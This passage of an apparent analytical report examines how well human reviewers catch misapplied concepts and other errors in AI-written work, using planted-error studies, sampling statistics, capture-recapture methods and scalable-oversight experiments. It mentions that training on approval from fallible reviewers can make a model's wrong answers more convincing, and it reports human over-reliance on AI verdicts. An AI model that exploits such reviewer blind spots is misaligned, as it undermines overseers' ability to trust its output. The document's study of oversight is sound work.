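Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, rated 12 videos on ten criteria without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each on a five-point scale, and could change their own ratings. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points away. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong and that they should verify its scores instead of copying them, but not that anyone had altered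 the scores. After discarding doubtful cases, the researchers compared 26 planted errors with 80 correct scores.

The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct scores. Choosing one of the two lowest levels of agreement counted as catching an error.

| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Two points from the AI's original score | 29% |
| Three points | 41% |
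| Four points | 55% |
| Score too high | 51% |
| Score too low | 40% |

On a scale from 1 to 5, a four-point error gives the lowest score to something that deserved the highest, or the reverse. The experts let 45% of these errors pass, although they had already watched the video and rated it themselves.

Smaller errors were harder to catch, much as people who saw a single AI suggestion were more easily misled by a legal category close to the right one. But some experts who accepted a score two points off may have thought it was fair. The experts' own first ratings agreed only moderately and were on average 0.87 points away from the reference score. One researcher set the reference scores after seeing the AI's comments and the experts' ratings. The overall result does not depend much on that researcher's judgement, since the experts distinguished planted errors from correct scores about equally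 well under four other ways of setting the reference.

The experts in the Taiwanese study caught scores that were too high more often than scores that were too low, but only nine scores were too high, so the difference may be due to chance. The Greek teachers in the study by Goulas and colleagues instead corrected harsh scores more fully than lenient ones.

#### Noticing an error without acting on it

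The experts revised their own ratings for only 21% of the planted errors, barely more than for correct scores (17%). Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognised a problem without changing their rating.

Leaving a rating unchanged was not necessarily a failure to act, because these experts had already given their own rating. Someone who gave a video 4 for vocabulary and disagreed with the AI's 1 was right to keep the 4. A change towards the wrong score would be more worrying, but this was rare. It happened in 17% of the revisions on planted errors, which works out at roughly 11 of 312 ratings.

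Unlike the experts in the study, a person reviewing an AI-written report is checking the text that goes to the client. If the reviewer doubts a sentence and does nothing, the error stays in. The study can't show how often that would happen, because nobody asked the experts to correct the AI's scores. It does show that people can have doubts without recording a correction, so an organisation that counts only corrections will underestimate what its reviewers noticed.

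#### An error that all twelve experts missed

Dong and colleagues left out any planted error that an expert could not confirm from the video alone. This made the test fairer, but it also removed errors that only someone who knows the subject can catch, and a reader needs that same knowledge to catch a misapplied concept.

One of the videos already contained an error of this sort. It was about meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and the narrator said that DNA replicates during prophase I, the first stage of the division. DNA actually replicates before the division begins. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts rated the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge.

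By the two-step test, this is a factual error rather than a fluent category error, because changing the name of the stage would correct it. But the experts missed it because the sentence used real terms from the right field and they did not know enough to object, and reviewers can miss misapplied concepts for the same reason. A biology teacher might have caught the error immediately. One example can't give a detection rate, but the 44% probably overstates how well these experts would have done with errors that required outside knowledge.

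### Errors that survived peer review

In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 peer-reviewed papers from three leading outlets for AI research. One copy of the model searched each paper for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or contradictions, and another removed false alarms from the list. The researchers told both copies to ignore matters of opinion, including choices about how to design an experiment.

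The checker flagged 4.66 mistakes per paper on average and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. People examined 316 of the flagged mistakes, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263, or 83%. They judged 86 of the confirmed mistakes to be substantive, meaning that the mistake could change a result or seriously confuse a reader. The substantive share would be lower in a random sample of papers, because the researchers chose papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake.

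To find out what the checker missed, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers. It found 60% of them.

| Where the mistake was | Share of all flagged mistakes | Share of planted mistakes the checker found |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas and proofs | 54.0% | 66.7% |
| Text, including wrong definitions | 31.4% | 55.9% |
| Tables and figures | 9.3% | 61.9% |
| Cross-references | 5.3% | 53.8% |

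The checker was somewhat worse at finding mistakes in text than in formulas. If planted mistakes are about as hard to find as real ones, correcting for this would raise the share of mistakes that are in text from 31% to only about 35%.

These categories show where a mistake was, not what kind it was, so the 31% is not the share of misapplied concepts. For example, a wrong number in a paragraph counts as a mistake in text. One paper stated that a dataset had 30 million pairs of items when it had about 0.3 million, a figure anyone could have looked up.

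Some of the mistakes in formulas and proofs, however, are misapplied concepts. A 2023 paper dealt with covariance matrices, which are tables showing how several quantities vary together. Such a matrix is always "positive semidefinite", which roughly means that no weighted sum of the quantities can have a negative variance. The paper correctly stated that two matrices had this property, but then claimed that their product must have it too, which is not true in general. The term is right and the step sounds routine, so a reader has to know or work out that the property doesn't always carry over to the product.

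A similar mistake had worse consequences in a 2020 paper on choosing actions over time. Its proof divided the probability density of one rule for choosing actions by the density of another. The second rule picked at random from a continuous range and had a density, but the first always picked one particular action, so it had no density and the ratio did not exist. According to the human expert who checked the paper, this invalidated three of its four main theoretical results. Specialists had reviewed both papers.

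These examples show that reviewers miss misapplied concepts, including important ones, but not that they miss them more often than other errors. Nobody knows how many mistakes of each kind the peer reviewers caught before publication. Formulas and proofs may dominate the list just because AI papers are full of them.

The audit's findings also make it hard to count false alarms in studies of peer review. If nearly every accepted paper contains real mistakes, a reviewer who criticises something the researchers did not plant may be right. The medical studies planted errors in papers that already had, or may have had, mistakes of their own, so a criticism that matches no planted error can't automatically be counted as a false alarm.

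The checker's false alarms are easier to study. Most happened because it misread a page's layout or symbols. But in one case, a paper had explicitly defined Z as a list of probabilities, and the checker called this an error, probably because AI papers usually use Z for something else.

#### Corrections to clinical trials

Published corrections, called errata, also record errors that survived review. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* examined 127 articles on clinical trials and found that 24 had at least one erratum. The errata covered 38 errors, of which the researchers classed 6 as major, 20 as minor and 12 as trivial.

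Several of their examples are mix-ups between related concepts. One article reported an improvement as significant when it was not. Another printed a table of severe adverse events where it should have shown serious ones. In drug trials, "severe" describes how intense a symptom is, while "serious" covers outcomes such as death or a stay in hospital, so a severe headache may not be serious. A third gave correct standard errors but labeled them standard deviations, which describe how much patients differ rather than how uncertain an average is.

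The terms in each pair are close in meaning, as in the Moses illusion, and authors, reviewers and editors all missed the errors. But the list also includes an ordinary numerical error, a study length given as 158 weeks instead of 216. The researchers counted errors by severity, not by kind.

Only 19% of these articles had a correction, while GPT-5 flagged at least one possible error in nearly every AI paper. The two fields differ, and a journal is unlikely to publish a correction for a wrong cross-reference. But much of the gap probably comes from how hard people looked for errors, since an article without a correction may still contain errors that nobody has reported.

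### Comparing kinds of error in the same report

Neither these studies nor the ones on automation bias compare how often reviewers detect misapplied concepts with how often they detect fabrications in the same AI-written reports. Dong and colleagues used AI output, but their planted errors were wrong scores. The medical and spreadsheet studies used work by people and were not designed to measure how often reviewers detect fabricated sources.

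The two closest studies, one of finance students and one of scientists reading about their own papers, had conflicting results. The *BMJ* reviewers did best on a concept they had been trained to check, which suggests that familiarity with the concepts explains much of the difference.

If that is right, how often reviewers catch a misapplied concept would depend on whether they have a routine for checking that concept and the information to carry it out. A competition economist might catch the error about bottle caps more reliably than a made-up reference, and an accountant might do the reverse. The third premise would then be true of only some reviewers.

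Audits of AI-assisted professional work could test this, but an auditor who starts by checking the references, where the Deloitte reports went wrong, will mostly find fabrications. To count misapplied concepts, someone who knows the subject has to check the work's claims and apply the two-step test to each error.

A consulting firm could also avoid the main weakness of re-examining finished work by keeping both the AI's first draft and the version its reviewers approved. Comparing the two would show which errors the reviewers removed, and a later expert check of the approved version would show which they missed. The firm could then calculate a detection rate for each kind of error without planting any, though the rate would be too high for any kind that the expert also missed.

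## What a spot check can show

The argument's fourth premise is that spot checks understate the number of fluent category errors. Whether they do depends on how many errors the reviewer misses and how many correct statements the reviewer flags. Auditors and veterinarians also judge a whole from a sample, and they have worked out much of the arithmetic.

### The chance of finding an error

Let p be the prevalence of errors, d the reviewer's detection rate and n the number of statements the reviewer reads. A randomly chosen statement leads to a discovery only if it is wrong and the reviewer notices, which has a probability of p × d, or pd. The reviewer therefore finds nothing in one statement with probability 1 − pd, and nothing in all n with probability (1 − pd)^n. The chance of finding at least one error is:

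1 − (1 − pd)^n

This assumes that the reviewer never flags a correct statement and that the statements are independent, neither of which is quite true in practice.

Suppose 5% of the statements in a model's reports misapply a concept, and a reviewer reads 60 of them. A reviewer who never misses an error has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The chance falls to 74% for a reviewer who catches 44% of errors, the rate at which the teaching experts caught planted scores, and to 45% for one who catches 20%.

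Vets use the same formula to decide how many herds to test for a disease. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* calculated that testing 106 herds would give a 95% chance of detecting this cattle disease if 3.5% of herds had it, assuming that the blood test detected 80% of cases. The test had detected 83% of cases under experimental conditions but only 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria, though later field trials gave 75 to 80%. At 59%, testing 106 herds would have given only an 89% chance of detection, and reaching 95% would have taken 144 herds. A reviewer's detection rate could also be lower at work than in a study.

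### When a check finds nothing

Suppose the reviewer reads 60 statements and finds no errors. If pd were 5%, the chance of this would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. So 5% is roughly the upper limit for pd at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of statements gives this limit quickly.

The limit applies to pd, the rate at which the reviewer finds errors. Dividing it by the detection rate, d, gives a limit on p, the rate at which the model makes them.

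| Detection rate | Upper limit on prevalence after 60 clean statements | Clean statements needed for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 60 |
| 44% | 11% | about 136 |
| 20% | 25% | 300 |

A limit of 25% means that the check can't rule out an error rate that high, though there may be no errors at all.

Auditors of American public companies follow *AS 2315*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's sampling standard. It gives examples of how many departures an auditor might accept from a company's own control, such as a rule that a manager must approve each payment. An auditor who relies heavily on the control might accept a rate of 5% or less, and one who has other evidence might accept 10% or more. If a reviewer who catches 44% of errors checked sixty statements in a report and found none, that would not establish that the report's error rate was below 5%, or even below 10%.

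Finding one error doesn't show that the error rate is above the limit. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* makes the same point about animal diseases. If 1% of statements were wrong, a reviewer who catches every error would find at least one in 45% of samples of 60 statements.

#### Reading every statement

A larger sample reduces what the PCAOB calls sampling risk, the risk that the sample is unlike the whole. It does not reduce nonsampling risk, which includes the auditor's failure to recognise a mistake in a document. Under the PCAOB's standard, such a failure makes a procedure "ineffective even if he were to examine all items". For example, if three of a report's 100 statements misapply a concept, a reviewer who catches 44% of such errors and reads all 100 statements has an 18% chance (0.56³) of missing all three.

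Nonsampling risk also includes choosing the wrong procedure. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who confirms the debts a company has recorded as owed to it won't discover those it failed to record. Similarly, a reviewer who only compares the bottle-cap report's percentages with the company's accounts will never discover that they are the wrong percentages for a market index, however many reports the reviewer checks this way.

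British auditors follow the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), which lists misinterpreting evidence as another example of nonsampling risk. Misinterpreting evidence is the closest of these examples to overlooking a misapplied concept.

The PCAOB says good planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible. This seems optimistic for misapplied concepts, since medical reviewers missed most of the serious errors in a paper even after training. An amended version of the PCAOB paragraph takes effect on 15 December 2026.

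### False alarms and the count of errors

So far, we have assumed that the reviewer never flags a correct statement. Suppose instead that the reviewer flags 10% of correct statements, as the teaching experts did, and still catches 44% of wrong ones. If 100 of 1,000 statements are wrong, the reviewer flags 44 of them and 90 of the 900 correct ones. That makes 134 flagged statements, or 13.4% of the total, and only about a third of those flagged are wrong.

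The reviewer missed more than half of the errors but still raised more flags than there were errors. The next table shows the results at other error rates. The last column assumes that someone checks every flag and correctly discards the false alarms.

| True prevalence | Share flagged | Share flagged after discarding false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.7% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 13.4% | 4.4% |
| 15% | 15.1% | 6.6% |
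| 30% | 20.2% | 13.2% |

If reviewers catch a fraction d of the errors and wrongly flag a fraction f of the correct items, the raw count is right on average when the true error rate p equals f/(1 − d + f), which is about 15% here. The count is too high when errors are rarer than that and too low when they are more common.

The fourth premise is therefore wrong for some checks. It holds if someone verifies the flags, as a careful organisation would before telling a client that a report contained errors, but it can fail if the organisation only counts them, especially when the model rarely makes errors.

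Audit rules also do not correct for errors that auditors miss in the items they examine. The PCAOB requires auditors to scale up the errors they find, so an auditor who finds $3,000 of overstatements in a twentieth of the items projects $60,000 for the whole. If the auditor caught only 44% of the overstatements in those items by value, the projection should be about $136,000.

#### Correcting the count

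Anyone who knows both of a reviewer's rates can work back from the share of statements flagged, q, to the true prevalence. The flags consist of real errors and false alarms:

q = pd + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (q − f)/(d − f)

In the example, this gives (0.134 − 0.10)/(0.44 − 0.10) = 0.034/0.34 = 0.10, the true prevalence. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same correction when an AI model judges other models' answers.

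The correction is exact only if all the rates it uses are exact. In a sample of 60, the reviewer would flag eight statements on average, but four or twelve would not be unusual. Twelve flags give an estimate of 29%, and four flags give −10%, an impossible value that Lee and colleagues' method would replace with zero. Even if the reviewer's rates are known exactly, the standard error of the estimate is about 13 percentage points.

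When most statements are correct, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate also changes the prevalence estimate a great deal. If the true false-alarm rate is 12% instead of 10%, a flagged share of 13.4% implies a prevalence of 4%, and if it is 8%, a prevalence of 15%. A larger error in the detection rate changes the estimate less. The estimate would be 11% with a detection rate of 40%, and 9% with a rate of 48%.

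An organisation that wants to correct its counts therefore has to measure how its reviewers judge correct statements as well as wrong ones. Lee and colleagues suggest testing the judge on about ten examples of each kind, then adding more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty. In one case they describe, a 95% interval narrower than ten percentage points requires about 200 test examples, even with an unlimited number of answers to judge.

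The difference d − f matters most for precision. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the variance of the corrected estimate grows with 1/(d − f)². Halving the difference makes the variance about four times as large. If the difference is zero, the reviewer flags right and wrong statements equally often, so the flags contain no information about prevalence.

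Fiedler also shows that a judge's rates can change with the work being judged. When the AI judge Mistral Large marked answers to biology questions, d − f was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Correcting one model's score with rates measured on the other can make the worse model look better. An organisation that measured its reviewers' rates on last year's model should therefore measure them again before correcting the count for a new one. It should not use the 44% and 10% from a study of teaching videos.

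### Clustered errors

A model that misunderstands a concept may misapply it in every sentence that depends on it. Suppose a firm has a large collection of reports, each with ten sentences about market concentration. In one report in ten, the model has calculated the concentration index from customers' shares, so all ten sentences are wrong. A reviewer who never misses an error reads 60 of the collection's sentences about market concentration.

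Suppose a tenth of the sentences are wrong. If a reviewer checks 60 sentences from 60 different reports, the chance of finding no errors is 0.9^60, or about 0.2%. If the reviewer instead reads all ten sentences in each of six reports, the chance of finding no errors is 0.9^6, or 53%. Both methods find the same number of errors on average, because a reviewer who reads whole reports finds either no errors or at least ten.

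Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of sentences taken from each report, and ρ (rho) measures how strongly errors cluster within a report. It is 0 if finding one wrong sentence doesn't change the chance that the others in the report are wrong, and 1 if the sentences in a report are either all correct or all wrong. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent sentences that would be equally informative.

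In the example, m is 10 and ρ is 1, so the design effect is 10 and the 60 sentences are equivalent to only six independent ones. If ρ were 0.3, the design effect would be 3.7 and they would be equivalent to about 16. The upper limit on pd after a clean check would then be roughly 17% instead of 5%, and with a detection rate of 44%, the upper limit on prevalence would be about 38%.

Taking one sentence from each report avoids most of this problem, but models often repeat a mistake when asked the same question again, so errors in different reports on the same subject may still be related. The reviewer's misses can also cluster. A reviewer who believes that reliance on one customer makes a market concentrated will approve all ten sentences if they all make that mistake.

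Clustering also affects what a reviewer should do after finding an error. Under the FRC's standard, auditors can't treat a mistake as a one-off until they have done extra work to show that it doesn't affect the rest of the population. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether a mistake came from, for example, carelessness or misunderstood instructions. A misapplied concept suggests a misunderstanding, which is more likely to recur than a swapped digit, so the reviewer should check every other sentence that uses the concept.

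### Estimating the detection rate

One reviewer's count of errors can't show how many that reviewer missed. Ten errors found could be half of 20 or a fifth of 50. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, note that collecting more counts of the same kind does not help, because the counts depend only on the error rate multiplied by the detection rate.

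#### Planting errors

An organisation can plant errors in its own reports. Suppose it plants 20 misapplied concepts, and a reviewer finds 12 of them along with nine real errors. The reviewer has found 60% of the planted errors. If the nine are also 60% of the real errors, the reports contained 15 real errors.

The planted errors have to be as hard to find as the real ones. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) cites an argument that defects planted in software are much easier to find than real ones. If the reviewer in the example catches only 30% of real errors, there were 30 of them, twice the estimate. The gap would probably be wider if the planted errors were wrong figures and the real ones were misapplied concepts.

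It takes less effort to ask reviewers what share of the errors they think they found, but the evidence on how accurate their estimates are is mixed. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which software inspectors' estimates had a median error of zero, but Panko's spreadsheet inspectors overestimated how well they had done.

#### Comparing two reviewers

The other method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. To estimate how many animals live in an area, biologists catch some, mark them and release them. They then catch a second group and count how many are marked. In a report, the errors that one reviewer finds correspond to the marked animals.

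Suppose two reviewers read the same report separately. One finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and six errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that the second reviewer catches half of all errors. If so, the 10 errors that reviewer found are half of a total of 20. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the number of shared errors, here 12 × 10/6 = 20. Together the reviewers found 16 different errors, so they probably missed about four.

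With counts this small, a variant by Chapman is safer. It adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result, giving 13 × 11/7 − 1, or about 19.4. It also works when the reviewers have no errors in common, where the simpler formula would divide by zero. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an earlier study that used this variant to estimate the total number of links in a citation network from two automatic searches. That study had no true count to check its estimate against.

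Both versions assume that all errors are equally easy to find. If the third premise is right and misapplied concepts are harder to find than wrong figures, the estimate will be too low. Suppose a set of reports contains 100 errors of each kind, and each of two reviewers independently finds 80% of the wrong figures and 20% of the misapplied concepts.

| | Wrong figures | Misapplied concepts | All errors |
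|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found by first reviewer | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Found by second reviewer | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Found by both | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| Estimate | 100 | 100 | 147 |

Each reviewer found half of the errors, but the second found 68% of the ones the first had found, because most of those were the easy ones. This overlap makes both reviewers look better than they are, so the estimate of the total number of errors is 53 too low.

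Estimating each kind separately fixes this in the example, but the reviewers have only four misapplied concepts in common, so a difference of one or two would change that estimate a lot. If neither reviewer can recognise a misapplied concept, separating the kinds doesn't help. In the smaller example, the report might contain 20 wrong figures and another 15 misapplied concepts that both reviewers would miss. The reviewers would still find 12 and 10 errors, with six in common, and the estimate would still be 20 when the true total was 35.

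Shared training or shared sources can have the same effect. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* warns of this problem in studies that estimate the number of cases by comparing hospital records with disease registers. The doctors who make the hospital diagnoses are often also responsible for notifying the registers, so a case in one is more likely to be in the other, and the estimate is too low. The review recommends using at least three sources. For a report, a third reviewer from a different profession would probably be more useful than one from the same team.

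The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on figures and the other on concepts, they will find few of the same errors, even if together they find nearly all of them. False alarms also raise the estimate if they add to the reviewers' counts but not to the overlap, so someone should remove them first.

Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on eight requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects, that software professionals at NASA had inspected. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no version was accurate enough to be useful. With three inspectors, even a version that allows for some defects being harder to find typically gave estimates 27% too low. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report that the method underestimates the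 remaining faults because software inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. Two reviewers can therefore show that a report probably contains more errors than they found, but a low estimate is not good evidence that few remain.

Matching errors can be difficult too, because two reviewers may describe one misunderstanding differently or notice it in different sentences. For the NASA documents, two people went through the lists and combined such duplicates. Gadrich and Katriel's method avoids matching by using only the number of errors each reviewer found in each report. It infers how many errors the reviewers have in common from their tendency to find more errors in the same reports. But the method needs many reports, and it assumes that errors occur independently. If misunderstood concepts make the number of errors vary more from report to report than chance would, its estimate of the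 total number of errors will also be too low.

### Checking each concept

To find misapplied concepts, a reviewer can list the concepts that a report's conclusions depend on and check each one by writing down what its definition requires and what the report applies it to. For a report on the bottle-cap maker, the list might look like this.

| Concept | What the definition requires | What the report applies it to | Does it fit? |
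|---|---|---|---|
| Market concentration | Competing firms' shares of a market | Four customers' shares of one firm's revenue | No |
| Customer concentration | Customers' shares of one firm's revenue | The same four shares | Yes |
| Effect of a sales tool | Growth with the tool compared with growth the same firms would have had without it | Growth of users compared with growth of non-users | No |

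The PCAOB similarly tells auditors to examine individually any item for which the risk of relying on a sample isn't justified, such as one large enough to distort the accounts by itself, and to sample from the rest. A concept that supports a recommendation to buy a company is a good candidate for individual examination.

Suppose ten of a report's 200 sentences misapply the same key concept, and a reviewer with a 44% detection rate reads 60 sentences chosen at random. If the reviewer has an independent 44% chance of noticing each wrong sentence they read, the chance of finding at least one is about 76%. If instead 44% of reviewers always recognise this misuse and the rest never do, the chance is about 43%.

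Checking the eight concepts takes eight comparisons instead of 60 readings. If the reviewer still had only a 44% chance of recognising the misuse, the check would do about as well as the worse of those two figures. It would do better if writing down the definition and the object made the mismatch easier to see, which is plausible because the reviewer then has something specific to compare.

One comparison per concept is enough only if the report always applies the concept to the same thing. The jar report defines market concentration correctly but misapplies it three pages later, so a reviewer who looked only at the first use would miss the error. The reviewer should start with the sentence that supports the conclusion, then search for other uses and check any that apply the concept to something different.

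The reviewer can also leave a concept off the list, particularly if the report relies on it without naming it, as when "driven by" introduces a causal claim. A reviewer who has the wrong definition will write it in the table and approve the error, so the definitions should come from the document or an authoritative source.

This kind of check does not estimate the share of wrong sentences, and it would miss most wrong figures and invented references. Such figures and references are more likely to be scattered through a report, so a random sample of sentences is a better way to look for them.

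## Experiments in helping reviewers find errors

Listing a report's key concepts gives a reviewer something specific to check, but a reviewer who doesn't know the subject may still not notice that a concept doesn't fit. Researchers in scalable oversight have tested whether AI help can make up for missing knowledge, and others have tested AI systems as reviewers. None of these experiments measured how often people catch misapplied concepts, so their relevance to the jar report depends on the kind of error each used.

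### Comparing non-experts with experts

Researchers need to know the right answer to tell whether a non-expert has judged an answer correctly, so they choose questions that experts can answer and non-experts usually can't. The non-experts answer alone and then with help from a model that is often wrong, and the researchers compare both sets of answers with the experts'. They call this design "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'. For the jar report, an economist would mark the sentences that misuse "concentration", and investors with no training in economics would look for them with and without help.

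Developers have a practical reason to run such experiments, because training a model on approval from reviewers who miss its errors can make its wrong answers more convincing.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues let people chat with an unreliable model while answering exam questions from MMLU and questions about long texts they had little time to read. People who used the model did substantially better than the model alone and better than they had done unaided.

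Saunders and colleagues reported in the same year that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. That figure alone doesn't show what share of the flaws they found, because a rise from 10% to 15% and one from 60% to 90% are both 50% increases. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) add that critics can invent problems. They also say that larger models write better critiques but produce work that is harder to criticise.

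In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' data and offered a less encouraging explanation of the result. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This fits a simple strategy in which people answer for themselves when they know the answer and otherwise accept the model's.

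That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody examines the model's reasoning. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for an expected score of 55%. A model gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. If the person relies on the model only for the questions they don't know, the expected score is 40% + (0.6 × 60%) = 76%. The person catches the model's errors only on questions they could have answered alone.

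An investor using the same strategy would catch the jar mistake only if they already knew what market concentration measures. The strategy also becomes less useful as models improve, because fewer of their errors will concern things users know. But the strategy does not explain the results on the long texts, where people may have contributed reading skills that the model lacked.

### Research that raises confidence in wrong answers

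Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments. They used two-option questions on surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and translation into Lojban, an invented language, so that participants would rarely know the answers.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, knowing that the model was usually but not always right. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly. Participants gave a first answer, chatted with the model and then answered again. Half of them first read arguments that a model had written for both options.

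Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model's was 75%. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored higher than the average participant without finding any errors. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well people review a model that is usually right.

Reading arguments for both sides did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but it did help when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. The result is consistent with Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment on illegal posts, in which arguments for several offences helped people avoid a wrong category that closely resembled the right one.

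The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which participants answered correctly even though the model's original answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer this time. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Questioning could also work on the jar report, because the model there can define market concentration. If the investor asked whose shares the definition requires, the model might give an answer that conflicts with its sentence in the report. But the investor would have to think of asking, and if the model consistently got the concept wrong, its answers would not conflict.

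The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

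After their research, both groups were on average more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have gained confidence in the conclusion whenever they found support for any claim in the answer. The research still helped somewhat, since people moved towards the model's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right.

The jar report could easily produce this false confidence. An investor who researched it for 20 minutes could confirm the 60% figure, the definition of a concentrated market and the risk of relying on one customer. Each confirmation would make the report look more reliable, but none would support the claim about the jar market.

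Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. Their average accuracy was also 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, especially since the researchers did not assign them at random. The researchers also caution that their results cover only these simple forms of help and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

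### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

An AI can help reviewers by giving them a verdict on a statement, an explanation or just the evidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared these forms of help using 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The study's AI checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they showed and judged whether the sentence was accurate. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for people working alone.

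The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. People outperformed the checker on the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less. The researchers therefore focused on those sentences and showed separate groups of people different parts of the checker's output.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the checker was right | Accuracy when the checker was wrong |
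|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, explanation and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with nothing |

People who saw the full output did best when the checker was right, but they also relied on it when it was wrong. Quotations without a verdict helped when the checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. A verdict alone did no statistically significant harm either, so the over-reliance came from combining a verdict with an explanation or a confidence score.

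The benefit didn't last into a later round, when people from the same pool had more practice and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and the full output with a confidence score made people less accurate than no help did.

These figures are split by whether the checker was right, not by whether the sentence was accurate, so they don't give the reviewers' detection rate or false-alarm rate.

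#### Why a search can miss a misapplied concept

A search works well when some source states the fact in question. If a report says that a company opened a factory in 2019 and the company's website says 2021, one quotation is enough to resolve the discrepancy. But a misapplied concept is usually a mistake about how a definition relates to a particular case, and nobody is likely to have published a page explaining, for example, that this jar maker's customers are not its competitors.

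If the checker split the jar sentence into parts, it could find good quotations for both the 60% figure and the definition of a concentrated market, and a reader who saw them might well approve the whole sentence.

Searching for sales figures for all jar makers would help, because they would show whether a few firms dominate the market. But someone would look for them only after asking what the definition requires. Even then, the figures would test the conclusion and not the reasoning.

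So the evidence has to match the parts of the definition. A useful display for market concentration would have one space for the competing firms and another for their market shares, and both would be empty for the jar report.

### Evidence for each legal requirement

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for reviewing court filings that uses a display much like this. The researchers worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles on cases in which companies that buy unpaid debts sue the debtors. If the debtor doesn't respond, the company can win by default, provided its documents meet a list of legal requirements.

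The tool divides each requirement into smaller questions. For the date of the last payment, it checks whether the complaint gives a date, whether a sworn declaration supports that date, and whether the company sued within four years of it. For each question, it shows a recommendation, an explanation and quotations that the reviewer can open in the original document.

After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the tool and some without. On average, the tool raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by 25.9%. The study is unusual in publishing both detection rates and false-alarm rates.

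| Consequence of the defect | Cases with a defect | Detected without tool | Detected with tool | False alarms without tool | False alarms with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court should refuse the judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% | 18% | 9% |
| Court should reduce the amount | 18 | 61% | 94% | 7% | 9% |
| Company should amend its documents | 44 | 86% | 89% | 31% | 18% |

For the first and last kinds of defect, the tool mainly prevented false alarms. The large gain in detection came from cases where the company asked for more in one document than in another. Part of that gain may come from speed, because students with the tool worked faster and the website marked any requirement left unfinished after ten minutes as satisfied.

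The students saw a verdict, an explanation and quotations together, the combination that led to over-reliance in Jain and colleagues' experiments. Here too, students accepted some of the tool's wrong recommendations and made errors they would have avoided without it. The tool still helped overall, probably because it was right 87 to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, while Jain and colleagues had deliberately chosen sentences on which their checker did badly.

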